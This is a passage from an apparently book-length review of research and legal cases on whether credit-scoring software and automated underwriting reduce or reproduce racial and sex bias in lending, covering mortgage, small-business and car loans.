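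The two studies agree that the proxy effect was small, and the consumer groups overstate a 1 percent effect. Insurance scores are still harder to defend than credit scores. It is easy to see why late payers tend to pay late again, but the FTC could not establish why a record of repaying loans predicts car accidents. Without that explanation, it is hard to know whether the score picks up carefulness, poverty or something else that differs between groups. The agency also tried hard to build an alternative score that predicted claims and narrowed the gaps between groups, but it failed.

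### Who gains from more flexible models

A points table adds up a few inputs. Machine-learning software can use thousands and find combinations that no analyst would try, so it has much more scope to reconstruct a missing characteristic. Suppose three unrelated facts about a borrower, one of them renting, are each true of 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Someone who rents has an 80 percent chance of being in group A. Someone for whom all three facts are true has a 98.5 percent chance, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 64 times 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2. The software would predict a 9.9 percent risk for that person, almost exactly what it would predict if it were given the person's group. Removing renting from the inputs would make little difference, because the other two facts still give a 94 percent chance of being in group A.

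Economists use the term triangulation for a model's use of inputs that stand in for a characteristic such as race. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from flexibility, an effect that would occur even if no input revealed anyone's race. A simple model gives many different people the same predicted risk. A flexible model splits them more finely, so some turn out safer than the simple model implied and others riskier, while the average stays the same. If one group has more people whose risk the simple model understated, that group loses on balance.

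"Predictably Unequal?" compares traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. It also widened the differences in estimated interest rates in a competitive market, both between groups and within them. Most of the change came from flexibility, the ability to fit more complex relationships between borrowers' characteristics and default. Much less came from triangulation, which means inferring a borrower's group from other inputs.

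The division between triangulation and flexibility matters for policy because a regulator could in principle find and remove the inputs that allow triangulation, but could limit flexibility only by making lenders use less accurate models. The finding also complicates the usual worry about machine learning, since the new model could widen the gap mainly by measuring differences in risk that the old model had blurred. Whether the wider gap is unfair depends on where those differences came from, not only on the model's accuracy.

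### An audit of an automated lender

The most detailed recent evidence comes from an online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, obtained data on 79,251 three-year loans the platform made in 2019, including every repayment and all the inputs to its risk model. They estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses and their sex from first names.

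They used a version of the outcome test that suits lenders that set a separate price for each borrower. If such a lender judges everyone's risk correctly and charges accordingly, loans to every group should earn about the same return after defaults. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has charged that group too much for its risk. Two groups' average default rates can differ for innocent reasons, as with the lender who applied the same 10 percent limit to both, but differences in return are harder to excuse when the price already accounts for risk.

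Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. Black borrowers and men therefore paid too little for their risk, and women paid too much.

Coots and colleagues considered two other explanations. First, the platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so loans to a safer group could earn less even if they were priced correctly. But Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, so their loans should have earned more. Second, Black borrowers and men might have shopped around more and accepted only good offers. To test this, the researchers used a second set of 125,345 applications to estimate what returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and found the same pattern.

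The most likely cause was a miscalibrated risk model. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a model on the same inputs without race or sex. It was accurate for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it underestimated how often Black borrowers defaulted and slightly overestimated how often women did. The platform's own prices showed the same pattern, since among borrowers charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

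Adding estimated race and sex to the model, which the law forbids lenders to do, corrected the errors. Approval rates would have fallen by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and risen by 1.5 points for women and about 1 point for the other racial groups. Average interest rates would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and hardly changed for anyone else.

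A lender could easily overlook such errors because they barely affect the model's overall accuracy. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a good borrower above a bad one, was 0.665 without race and sex and 0.667 with them. This also fits with Blattner and Nelson's finding that training separate models for minority applicants barely improved how well scores ranked people within a group. Such a measure can miss these errors, because a model can rank women correctly while overstating the risk of all of them.

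The audit is limited because it covers only one lender and relies on guesses about race, which Coots and colleagues think may understate the gaps. The direction of the result for Black borrowers is still well supported, since the Federal Reserve in 2007 and Bakker and colleagues more recently found the same underprediction in much larger populations. The overcharging of women fits Durand's 1941 finding that women were better risks than men.

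### Whether blindness is fair

The renting example shows why it matters whether a lender ignores groups or uses them. The table gives the default risk, in percent, that a lender would predict for each kind of applicant if renting has no real effect on default.

| Applicant | True risk | Group ignored | Group used in fitting only | Group used in fitting and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, rents | 10 | 9 | 7.5 | 10 |
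| Group A, owns | 10 | 6 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Group B, rents | 5 | 9 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Group B, owns | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 5 |

Only the predictions in the last column are accurate, and they treat applicants differently because of their group. If the lender uses group only to fit the model, the penalty for renting disappears, but its predictions for each group are less accurate on average than when it ignored group. A lender can't make predictions that are accurate for both groups and the same for everyone with the same file unless it finds out what causes the difference between the groups.

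The argument against blind scoring is that it charges some people for other people's defaults. On the audited platform, women paid more than their risk justified because the model pooled them with men. Coots and colleagues argue that the ban on using race and sex made sense when loan officers had discretion, because an officer who considered an applicant's race was likely to misuse it. A formula has no such prejudice, and removing the information leaves it with errors that fall on particular groups. The ban also fails to keep the information out if the software can infer it from other inputs.

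Defenders of blindness can object that the correction would give Black applicants fewer loans at higher prices, in a country where lenders and federal agencies helped create the differences in wealth that make default more likely. The corrected model would also still rely on group averages. Everyone in group A is equally risky in the table, but a real group contains many reliable people, so the objection to Bill Fair's proposal in 1979 applies here too, and a better algorithm wouldn't resolve it.

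Race would itself be a proxy in such a model. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with similar finances may differ in whether friends and family can lend them money in a crisis. If so, the accurate remedy is to measure that support, and a lender that uses race instead is relying on a proxy, as the lender in the example did with renting. But Coots and colleagues doubt that anyone knows which facts would close the gap or could feasibly collect them.

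Adding sex to scoring formulas but leaving out race would make credit cheaper for women without making it more expensive for Black borrowers. Someone who wants formulas to help disadvantaged groups might prefer this, but accuracy can't justify it, since the same argument supports adding both. The choice needs a separate principle about which groups the law should protect from accurate predictions, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act treats race and sex alike.

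The law professor Talia Gillis argued in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that regulators should stop relying on inputs to decide whether a formula is fair. Gillis simulated loan pricing with mortgage data to examine the usual proposals of excluding protected characteristics, excluding their proxies as well, and limiting lenders to an approved list of inputs. Excluding race achieves little because so many other facts are correlated with it. Excluding the proxies is impractical because almost every useful input is a proxy to some degree. An approved list makes predictions less accurate, which can shut out people whom ordinary credit data describe badly. Including a protected characteristic can sometimes reduce the gap between groups.

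Lenders also face a legal risk if regulators police proxies. Sandy, Chance and colleagues note in a law journal that the traditional disparate-impact rules tolerated a proxy that served a legitimate business purpose. They warn that with a model nobody can inspect, any finding that it has picked up race could count as a violation.

Gillis proposed that regulators run a lender's pricing formula on a set of borrowers and compare what different groups would pay, instead of examining the inputs. This would catch triangulation, which a search through the inputs could easily miss. Regulators would still have to decide which borrowers count as similar and how large a gap is too large, so people would still argue about fairness when making those choices. Federal policy has since moved in the opposite direction. The 2026 version of Regulation B covers only intentional discrimination, so it does not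 apply to software that overcharges women by accident.

Lenders and state regulators could still use the test that Coots and colleagues applied, which needs only each borrower's likely group and the payments on each loan. But the test checks prices, not approvals, so a lender that refused some Black applicants at random and charged fair rates to those it approved would pass.

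## What happened when automated systems replaced people

The most direct way to measure how automation changes bias is to have people and software judge the same applications, or to follow a lender as it switches from one to the other. Few researchers have had the records to do either. Their estimates of how much bias disappeared differ, mostly because they studied different markets and measured different kinds of bias.

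### Freddie Mac's test of its own software

Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector, an automated underwriting system, in 1995. A lender entered the details of an application, and the software rated it "accept" or "caution". An application rated "caution" could still be approved, but the lender had to supply more paperwork or share some of the risk. Senator Carol Moseley Braun asked Freddie Mac and its rival Fannie Mae to promise in writing that such systems would be good for borrowers. Freddie Mac replied in 1996 that its models would be more accurate than human underwriters and leave less room for discrimination. In the San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), a Freddie Mac director called automated underwriting "faster and fairer" than manual underwriting. By then the software handled about 40,000 applications a day, as many as in all of 1995.

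The company's main evidence was a 2002 study by Susan Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn. Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, which charged lenders about $20 for each application they ran through the software. Gates, Waldron and Zorn reprinted the comparison in a 2003 follow-up, *Automated Underwriting*.

The study covered nearly 1,000 mortgages from 1993 and 1994, which Freddie Mac had bought from a large lender under an affordable-housing programme. Human underwriters had rated the loans, and the researchers ran the same files through copies of the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector. Because Freddie Mac owned even the loans the underwriters had doubted, the researchers could see how every borrower had repaid by the middle of 2001. This avoided the usual problem of not knowing how refused applicants would have repaid.

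In the table, a late-payment rate of 1 is the average for all the loans, counting those that fell at least 90 days behind.

| Who accepted the loan | Share of loans, 1995 version | Late-payment rate | Share of loans, 2000 version | Late-payment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and software | 24.0 percent | 0.21 | 44.7 percent | 0.66 |
| Software only | 20.8 percent | 0.21 | 42.7 percent | 0.75 |
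| People only | 27.5 percent | 1.75 | 6.9 percent | 3.52 |
| Neither | 27.7 percent | 1.52 | 5.8 percent | 2.55 |

The people and the 1995 software disagreed about nearly half of the loans, and the software was right far more often. Loans that only the software accepted were as safe as those that both accepted. Loans that only the people accepted were the worst group.

Combining the rows makes the underwriters look even worse. The loans they accepted fell behind at 1.03 times the average rate and the loans they doubted at 0.96 times, so their ratings were no better than chance. Loans that the 1995 software rated doubtful were nearly eight times as likely to fall behind as loans it accepted.

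The test may have been unfair to the underwriters. A lender had already approved all of these loans, so the obviously bad applications were missing, and the underwriters may have been checking files against written guidelines more than predicting default. The 2000 version also drew on several more years of loan records than the underwriters had. It flagged only about 125 loans, too few to conclude much about those borrowers.

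The 1995 software was also slightly stricter than the human underwriters, accepting 45 percent of the loans when they accepted 52 percent. The 2000 version accepted 87 percent. Gates and colleagues found the same trend when they ran the same 2002 applications through successive versions. The 1995 version accepted 52 percent of low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83 percent. The gap between these households and better-off ones shrank from more than 18 percentage points to about 7. So most of the gain for poorer borrowers came after software had replaced people, as Freddie Mac revised its model and accepted more applicants at all income levels.

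Part of that change was a new rule about how much people could borrow. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2024) finds that lenders that adopted Loan Prospector increased the share of their loans that were large relative to the borrower's income by around 30 percent. The places where early adopters did business also had an early housing boom. The new rule helped applicants by loosening the limit on debt, and a loan officer with the same limit might have approved their loans too.

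The comparison is also better evidence about accuracy than about bias, because it doesn't separate the loans by race. Gates and colleagues report that the 2002 study found the software more accurate than people for both minority and other families, and that each new version raised approvals most for minority families. But underwriters may have failed to tell good loans from bad ones because of prejudice or simply because of poor judgment.

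Freddie Mac had reasons to want a favourable answer. *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants*, an article in the trade publication Inside Mortgage Finance, suggested that the study could be pivotal in new class-action lawsuits against the company and Fannie Mae. The figures may still be right, but Freddie Mac kept the details of its software secret, so nobody outside the company could check them by rerunning it.

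Other evidence from the time was less encouraging. Collins, Harvey and Nigro (2002), in *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review*, studied a bank with its own scoring model and found that applying the model strictly led to more refusals of low- and moderate-income households. The model relied on factors such as income and enquiries from finance companies, and probably missed strengths that a person reading the file would have noticed. Perry, who had helped write the Freddie Mac study, later co-wrote *Algorithms for All* (Perry and Martin, 2023), which called the evidence that digital tools in mortgage lending had widened access for poorer and minority households "lacking and inconclusive at best".

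The software's advantage in accuracy may also depend on stable conditions. Khoei (2025) found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, when lenders' data became much less reliable, default rates on car loans approved by software rose substantially relative to those approved by human underwriters. Most comparisons between people and software, including Freddie Mac's, come from calmer periods that resembled those the software was trained on.

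### How much lenders added to the software's refusals

By the late 2010s, most mortgage applications went through automated underwriting, but a human underwriter still made the final decision. Researchers could therefore study how much bias people added to the software's recommendations. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, did so using confidential federal records of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. All had gone through the automated systems of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to people with small down payments. These systems may not use race or neighbourhood.

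The researchers described the two decisions with two formulas:

software's recommendation = g(X, u)

lender's decision = h(X, u, w, r) + e

Here X is the information in the federal records, such as credit score, debts and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The software also uses u, facts missing from those records, such as the applicant's cash reserves. The lender may consider further facts, w, and may illegally consider race, r. Human error is e. The researchers wanted to find out how much r mattered, which was difficult because they could see only X and the two decisions.

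Lenders refused 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants, a gap of about 9 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. If lenders had replaced all their human underwriters with the software and followed its decisions, the gap would still have been about 9 points.

Lenders refused more people in every group than the software recommended, partly because many set their own stricter limits. Among applicants with the same recommendation, the gap in refusal rates between Black and white applicants was 4.3 percentage points. After the researchers also accounted for credit score, debts, loan size, income and lender, the gap fell to 2 points. The equivalent gaps were 1 point for Hispanic applicants and 1.4 points for Asian applicants. The journal version of the Boston study, which used a similar method on data from 1990, found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black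 and Hispanic applicants.

Bhutta and colleagues doubted that discrimination explained even the full 2 points, so they looked for an unexplained gap in the software's own recommendations. Among applicants who looked the same in the federal records, the software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend approval for a Black applicant than for a white one. Because the software was not given applicants' race, they concluded that Black applicants had weaker finances in ways the records didn't show, and that lenders might refuse them for the same reason. The software's unexplained gap was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so this explanation works less well for them.

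Among the 100 largest lenders, at least 85 refused each minority group more often than similar white applicants, and at least ten had a gap of 4 percentage points or more. The gaps were largest at the strictest lenders, measured by how often they refused white applicants, and close to zero at the least strict. If strict lenders are tougher about cash reserves and other facts missing from the records, they will refuse more applicants from any group with smaller reserves. Their loans also performed better than expected, which suggests that they were strict about things that predict repayment.

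That result could also reflect bias, because a lender that refuses many people the software would accept is using more human judgment, which gives bias more opportunities. The performance of its loans makes hidden risk the more likely explanation, but doesn't rule out some bias in deciding which borderline applicants got the benefit of the doubt.

Research on monthly quotas by Giacoletti and colleagues makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to hidden risk. Early in the month, their unexplained gap was about the same size as the other researchers', but it had almost vanished by the end. Borrowers' choice of closing date explains only part of that decline, and an applicant's cash reserves don't depend on the loan officer's deadline. The two groups of researchers therefore disagree about what causes the gap.

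Bhutta and colleagues also found evidence that fits the quota research. Minority borrowers reported worse service from their lenders. Lenders that refused minority applicants who were indistinguishable in the records from approved white applicants often said that they couldn't verify something or that the application was incomplete. A loan officer can help fix either problem. However, the researchers found no clear sign that lenders discouraged minority customers from applying or understated their income. The gaps also weren't clearly smaller at online lenders, or larger in places with more racial hostility or less competition.

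The study tested only for unequal treatment. It treated the software's risk assessments as accurate, so if the software overstated the risk of some Black applicants, the study would count their refusals as explained. The researchers also left open whether lenders were justified in being stricter than the software when the government carried most of the risk of default. A strict limit can have unequal effects even when a lender applies it to everyone. When Bhutta and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, they kept their estimate of an unexplained gap of 1 to 2 points.

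### Emergency loans with no credit risk

Mortgage studies always leave open the possibility that hidden differences in risk explain racial gaps in lending. The Paycheck Protection Program, which lent more than $800 billion to American businesses during the pandemic, removed that possibility. The government guaranteed every loan in full, so lenders had no money at stake in a borrower's ability to repay, and creditworthiness gave them no reason to treat Black and white owners differently. The government also set each loan's size as a fixed share of the business's payroll. Private lenders chose whom to serve and earned a fee based on the loan amount. Some received 100 or even 1,000 times their usual number of applications and had to decide which to process first.

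Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, used records of these loans from April 2020 to February 2021. They estimated the race of the owners of 4.2 million businesses from names and locations. The automation they studied did clerical work, such as taking in applications and checking payrolls, and did not predict who would default. Online lenders (fintechs) were the most automated and small banks the least.

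Black-owned businesses received 26.5 percent of the fintechs' loans, 6.2 percent of those from the four largest banks and 3.3 percent of those from small banks. Fintechs made 17.4 percent of all the loans but 53.6 percent of those to Black-owned businesses.

Automation could have had this effect through three channels. First, lenders earn less on small loans, and Black-owned businesses tended to need smaller loans. A 5 percent fee brings in $500 on a $10,000 loan and $10,000 on a $200,000 loan, for much the same paperwork, so a lender with slow manual processes has good reason to leave small businesses until last. Second, an online lender can serve neighbourhoods without bank branches. Third, software takes over choices that a prejudiced employee might have made, such as which application to process next.

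To separate the effects, the researchers compared businesses of the same type, in the same place, with loans of the same size. Black-owned businesses were 40 percentage points more likely than others to get their loan from a fintech before this adjustment, and 12.1 points more likely after it. About 70 percent of the difference therefore came from the type and location of the business, mainly through the first two channels. The remaining 12.1 points could reflect bias at the banks or other factors, such as where owners preferred to apply.

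Two further comparisons dealt with that problem. Some small banks began the programme with manual processing and then hired a software company to automate it. Before they automated, 4.4 percent of their loans went to Black-owned businesses. Afterwards, that share rose by 6 percentage points more than at similar banks that had not automated. Adjusting for the size of the loans and the type and location of the businesses reduced the gain to 4.3 points, so the first two channels explain less than a third of it in this comparison.

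The other comparison used Lendio, an online marketplace that passed about 280,000 completed applications to banks and fintechs. Applicants had no say in which lender received theirs, and the assignment was close to random. Black-owned businesses were as likely as others to get the loan at fintechs, but 3.9 percentage points less likely at conventional banks, or about 12 percent in relative terms. The gap was larger at small banks. Black-owned businesses whose applications went to a bank were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up without a loan from any lender.

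That is strong evidence that people at the banks treated similar applicants differently. Howell and colleagues also found that Black owners relied more on fintechs in areas with more racial hostility, measured in six ways, including racist Google searches and tests of people's attitudes. Automating a bank helped Black owners more in those areas too. These measures describe the loan officers' neighbours, not the officers themselves, but the pattern is what one would expect if prejudice affected which files got attention.

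The gap could have had an innocent explanation, since many banks served their own customers first. The researchers checked this with bank statements from about 170,000 businesses. Banks did favour their customers, but Black owners in this sample were about as likely as others to have a bank relationship. The gap arose among the 72.6 percent of businesses that got their loan from a bank or fintech where they had no checking account. The statements came from Ocrolus, a software firm that analyses financial documents for lenders and so had some interest in showing that automation was fair. One of the researchers worked there and another was an unpaid contractor.

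Equal approval rates can also come from careless checking, since a lender that approved every application without reading it would have no racial gap. The researchers report that differences in fraud can't fully explain their results, but fully guaranteed loans are still a poor guide to lending where the lender loses money on bad loans. The study also doesn't show how fair a credit score would be, because none of these lenders needed one.

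The benefit of wider reach depends on people being willing to apply online. In a 2019 national survey, 84 percent of white renters and 72 percent of Black renters said they would do business with a financial institution online, according to Perry and Martin. During the pandemic, many owners had little choice but to apply that way.

### Indian lenders who let software choose

*How Costly Are Cultural Biases?*, by Francesco D'Acunto, Pulak Ghosh, Rajiv Jain and Alberto Rossi, studies lenders on an Indian peer-to-peer platform. Unlike bank loan officers, these lenders use their own money and have no supervisor. They choose whom to lend to from a list of strangers' requests. The platform later offered a tool that matched lenders with borrowers automatically, which made it possible to compare the loans the same person made before and after using it.

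When lenders chose borrowers themselves, they favoured their own religious or social group, and those loans performed worse than their other loans. By the outcome test, they had held their own group to a lower standard, at their own expense. When an automated tool matched them with borrowers, much of this favouritism disappeared. Lenders could reject a match but rarely did, even when the borrower came from a group they had avoided before. This suggests the favouritism came more from mistaken beliefs about who would repay than from conscious dislike, since lenders who disliked a group would have been more likely to reject the match.

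This is the clearest case of bias being removed in any of these studies, because the same lenders made both sets of choices. But it measures lenders' bias, not how borrowers fared. A borrower ignored by one lender may have found another, so each group's total borrowing could have changed much less than any one lender's choices did. The software also matched people using the platform's judgment of risk, and the comparison can't show whether that judgment was fair.

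### The price of a mortgage

A lender can approve two groups equally often and still charge one of them more. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) looked at interest rates on mortgages that lenders sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, or that the FHA insured.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take over the risk of default for a fee, which comes from a grid based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same cell therefore present the lender with the same credit risk. If the lender charges one of them more, the reason must be something other than credit risk. The researchers argued that only credit risk would justify a racial gap in rates under the effects test.

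Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers with the same risk, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority families. By one estimate, this cost them more than $450 million a year. On loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was similar at fintechs and other lenders. On FHA loans, the gap was smaller at fintechs, at least for loans made from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

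An earlier version of the research, from 2019, was more favorable to algorithms. In it, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that fintechs discriminated about 40 percent less than face-to-face lenders, a figure many people still quote. The NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* reports that minority borrowers buying a home paid an extra 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or roughly $9 a month on a 30-year loan of $200,000 at about 4 percent.

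The researchers suggested that lenders charged more where they had few competitors, or to borrowers who were unlikely to shop around. Replacing loan officers with software does not change the lender's goal of earning as much as possible. An algorithm designed for that goal can set prices the same way, without any prejudice, if it has data showing which borrowers accept the first offer.

The 2019 version also covered approvals. Lenders who met their customers rejected minority applicants about 6 percent more often than similar non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no such difference. The paper estimated that lenders wrongly rejected 740,000 to 1.3 million minority applications between 2009 and 2015. The approval analysis is the weakest part of the work because, as Bhutta and colleagues point out, its estimates of rejection gaps did not account for credit scores and other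 key facts about applicants. Their own unexplained gap fell to 1 or 2 percentage points once they included those facts.

The pricing result is disputed too. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo argued in 2021 that comparisons of interest rates can mislead because borrowers may pay upfront fees, called discount points, for a lower rate. Suppose two borrowers are offered the same terms, but one pays $2,000 in points and the other pays nothing and accepts a higher rate. Comparing only their rates would wrongly suggest that the lender had overcharged the second borrower. They found that on FHA loans, differences in how often groups paid points might account for the apparent gap.

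In the 2018 and 2019 data, Bhutta and colleagues estimated the unexplained difference in rates at 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Unexplained upfront fees added $40 and $80, respectively. By these estimates, lenders did overcharge these borrowers, but only slightly, and by much less than the 2019 estimate for home buyers.

In a study by Tyler Haupert that Perry and Martin describe, fintechs had smaller racial gaps in approvals than traditional lenders, but larger gaps between Black and white borrowers in who received subprime terms. Looking only at approvals would make the fintechs seem fairer. This is only one study of an unsettled question, but a lender that closes the gap in approvals by offering worse loans has not removed the bias.

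### Why the answers differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. The studies of Indian lenders and of Lendio's applicants measured how people treated similar borrowers, and found that software treated them more equally. Bhutta and colleagues measured the same thing in mortgages and found little unequal treatment left for software to remove. They also measured the total gap in refusals, which software would have left almost unchanged.

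Both findings can be true of the same lender. In the mortgage data, unequal treatment by people could account for at most 2 points of the 9-point gap between Black and white applicants. A bank that eliminated it would still have a gap of at least 7 points, which comes from differences in credit scores, debts and savings.

In the San Francisco Fed's overview, Calvin Bradford, the consultant who later criticised the Federal Reserve's 2007 report, used a deliberately extreme example to show how such a gap can arise. Of 100,000 applicants, 30,000 score below the cut-off of 620, and one in ten of those will default. All 10,000 minority applicants are below the cut-off, but only 20,000 of the 90,000 white applicants are. The lender refuses 9,000 minority applicants who would have repaid, or 90 percent of all minority applicants, and 18,000 white applicants who would have repaid, or 20 percent of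 all white applicants. Below the cut-off, the score is equally accurate for both groups, and the lender applies the same rule to everyone. Comparing loan officers with software would not reveal the harm, because an unprejudiced officer using the same cut-off would refuse the same people.

The effect of automation also depends on the market, because software has the most bias to remove where staff have the most freedom to decide. Lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program had no risk-based reason to refuse anyone, so human decisions caused most of whatever gap remained between similar businesses, and software could close it. Banks making these emergency loans in 2020 were also in a hurry and had little guidance on whom to serve first. Risk matters much more in mortgage lending. Mortgage lenders also report every applicant's race to the government and expect examiners to check the results,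 so their staff had probably become more careful since 1990.

The systems also did different jobs. Checking a payroll does not require distinguishing between two owners with the same documents, but setting a price depends on differences between customers, which may include their willingness to accept a higher rate. The evidence that automation reduces bias is therefore strongest for clerical work and for choosing among similar applicants, and weakest for pricing. The table sets out the five studies.

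| Study | What software did | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, Perry and Zorn, as reprinted by Gates and colleagues | Rated the risk of mortgages | People and software rated the same files, nearly 1,000 loans | Software predicted late payment far better, and later versions accepted many more loans | Freddie Mac's staff tested its own product, and the reprinted results don't separate borrowers by race |
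| Bhutta and colleagues | Recommended approval or refusal of mortgages | Lenders' decisions and software's recommendations, nearly 9 million applications | Software alone would leave a gap of about 9 points between Black and white applicants, and lenders' unequal treatment explains at most 2 | Treats the software's view of risk as correct |
| Howell and colleagues | Processed paperwork for guaranteed business loans | Banks before and after automating, and applicants assigned almost at random | Share of loans to Black-owned businesses rose by 6 points from 4.4 percent, and fintechs had no racial gap in approvals | No credit risk, so it can't test scores |
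| D'Acunto and colleagues | Matched individual lenders with borrowers in India | The same lenders before and after using the tool | Favouritism towards lenders' own groups largely disappeared | Measures lenders' choices, not borrowers' access to credit |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Approved and priced mortgages | Online and traditional lenders, for borrowers of equal risk | Price gaps on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans were similar at both, and smaller at fintechs on some FHA loans | Differences in upfront fees may explain part of the gap |

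## Human choices that remain around the score

People decide how a credit score affects approvals and interest rates. Someone at the lender chooses the cut-off and decides who may make exceptions, and sometimes a person outside the lender sets the final price. *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards* (Skanderson and Ritter, 2014) describes card issuers that automate almost every decision and others whose software approves the strongest applicants, refuses the weakest and leaves the rest to staff. The Boston study found most of the bias among applicants in the middle. Lawsuits since the 1990s suggest that bias can enter through any of these choices, though most of the lenders settled, so courts rarely tested the evidence.

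### Two cut-offs for one credit card

In 1993 Associates National Bank, a Delaware credit-card bank, began offering a MasterCard with Unocal, which ran petrol stations in California. From late 1994 customers could apply in English or Spanish. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint* against the bank, it labelled the Spanish applications "Hispanic" and kept their data in a separate computer file. The bank scored both kinds of application and set a minimum score for each of five risk levels.

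In early 1996 the bank lowered the minimum scores and raised the credit limits, but only for the English-language file. On the invented card, this would be like lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 for people who used the English form, so a renter with 80 points would get credit by applying in English but not in Spanish. The difference lasted until April 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, was conducting a routine examination.

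The department sued in March 1999, alleging that the bank had discriminated intentionally. It also objected that the bank had left Spanish-language cardholders out of promotions, such as lower rates for consolidating debts. The bank denied breaking the law. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement Between United States of America and Associates National Bank*, filed in January 2001, the bank blamed an "inadvertent computer programming error" that nobody had known about. Without admitting liability, it agreed to pay $1.5 million, including $3,000 for each applicant whom the higher cut-off had shut out.

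The bank's explanation is believable, because a programmer who updates a main file can easily forget a separate one. But the error could affect Spanish-language applicants only because someone had earlier decided to put them in their own file. Testing the formula for bias would have missed the problem, since the bank changed only what it did with the scores. An examiner could find it, though, by comparing two short lists of numbers, which is much easier than working out what hundreds of loan officers were thinking.

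### Overrides at a Mississippi bank

A loan officer makes a high-side override by refusing someone with a passing score, and a low-side override by approving someone with a failing score. Deposit Guaranty National Bank in Mississippi scored about two-thirds of its applications for home-improvement loans, with points for things like income and time in the job. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint* against the bank, its officers could make either kind of override almost as they liked.

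From 1995 to 1997 the bank refused 32 percent of Black applicants for home-improvement loans and 8.9 percent of white applicants. Both figures include applicants it hadn't scored. The OCC examined the scored applications and found many decisions that contradicted the score, with poorly documented reasons. After controlling for the other factors the bank used, the OCC concluded that Black applicants were at least three times as likely to be refused as similar white applicants. The government alleged that officers refused Black applicants with passing scores more often than white applicants with passing scores, and approved Black applicants with failing scores less often than white applicants with failing scores.

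An examiner can test for this by calculating override rates separately for each group. Here is an invented bank with 1,000 applicants from each.

| Group | Passed | High-side overrides | Failed | Low-side overrides | Approved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 40 (5 percent) | 200 | 60 (30 percent) | 820 |
| Black | 500 | 50 (10 percent) | 500 | 50 (10 percent) | 500 |

If officers had followed the score strictly, the bank would have approved 800 white applicants and 500 Black applicants, so the overrides barely changed the totals. But if officers had overridden Black applicants' scores at the same rates as white applicants' scores, the bank would have approved 625 Black applicants. Looking only at approval rates would miss this difference and make the score seem responsible for nearly the whole gap.

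Even such different rates don't prove bias, because officers mostly make exceptions for people who just miss the cut-off. Suppose 150 of the 200 white applicants who failed were near misses, but only 125 of the 500 Black applicants who failed were. If officers approved 40 percent of the near misses in each group and no one else, they would make the 60 and 50 low-side overrides in the table. An examiner has to compare people with similar scores, then read the files to see whether officers accepted the same excuses from both groups. Poor documentation makes the second step very hard.

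Deposit Guaranty said that legitimate reasons explained the differences. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, the bank admitted nothing but put $3 million into a compensation fund. The parties based the sum on an average of $12,000 per refused application, which implies about 250 people. In *Deposit Guaranty National Bank to Settle Allegations of Lending Discrimination* (1999), the department called this its first case over loan decisions based partly on a credit score.

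The bank's new owner had already taken overrides away from branch officers. It moved decisions to a central unit, limited the percentage of overrides and had senior staff review every refusal. The settlement also permanently banned the old scoring system, even though the government's complaint was about the officers who ignored it.

### The dealer's part of the interest rate

Car loans separate the formula from human judgment more clearly than either of these cases. In the early 2000s, about 80 percent of American car loans began at a dealership. The dealer sent the customer's details to a lender, which used a risk model to put the customer in a credit tier and quoted the dealer an interest rate, called the buy rate. The dealer could then add a mark-up without telling the customer, and usually kept about three-quarters of it. Raising the rate from 6 to 9 percent on a five-year, $20,000 loan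 adds about $1,710 in interest, of which the dealer would keep roughly $1,280.

In 1998 borrowers sued the lending arms of General Motors (GMAC) and Nissan, alleging that this practice made Black customers pay more. Their lawyers hired Mark Cohen, a Vanderbilt University professor, as an expert witness. In *Imperfect Competition in Auto Lending*, Cohen (2006) analysed records that the lenders had to hand over, and identified many customers' race from the driving-licence records of 14 states. The averages below include customers who paid no mark-up.

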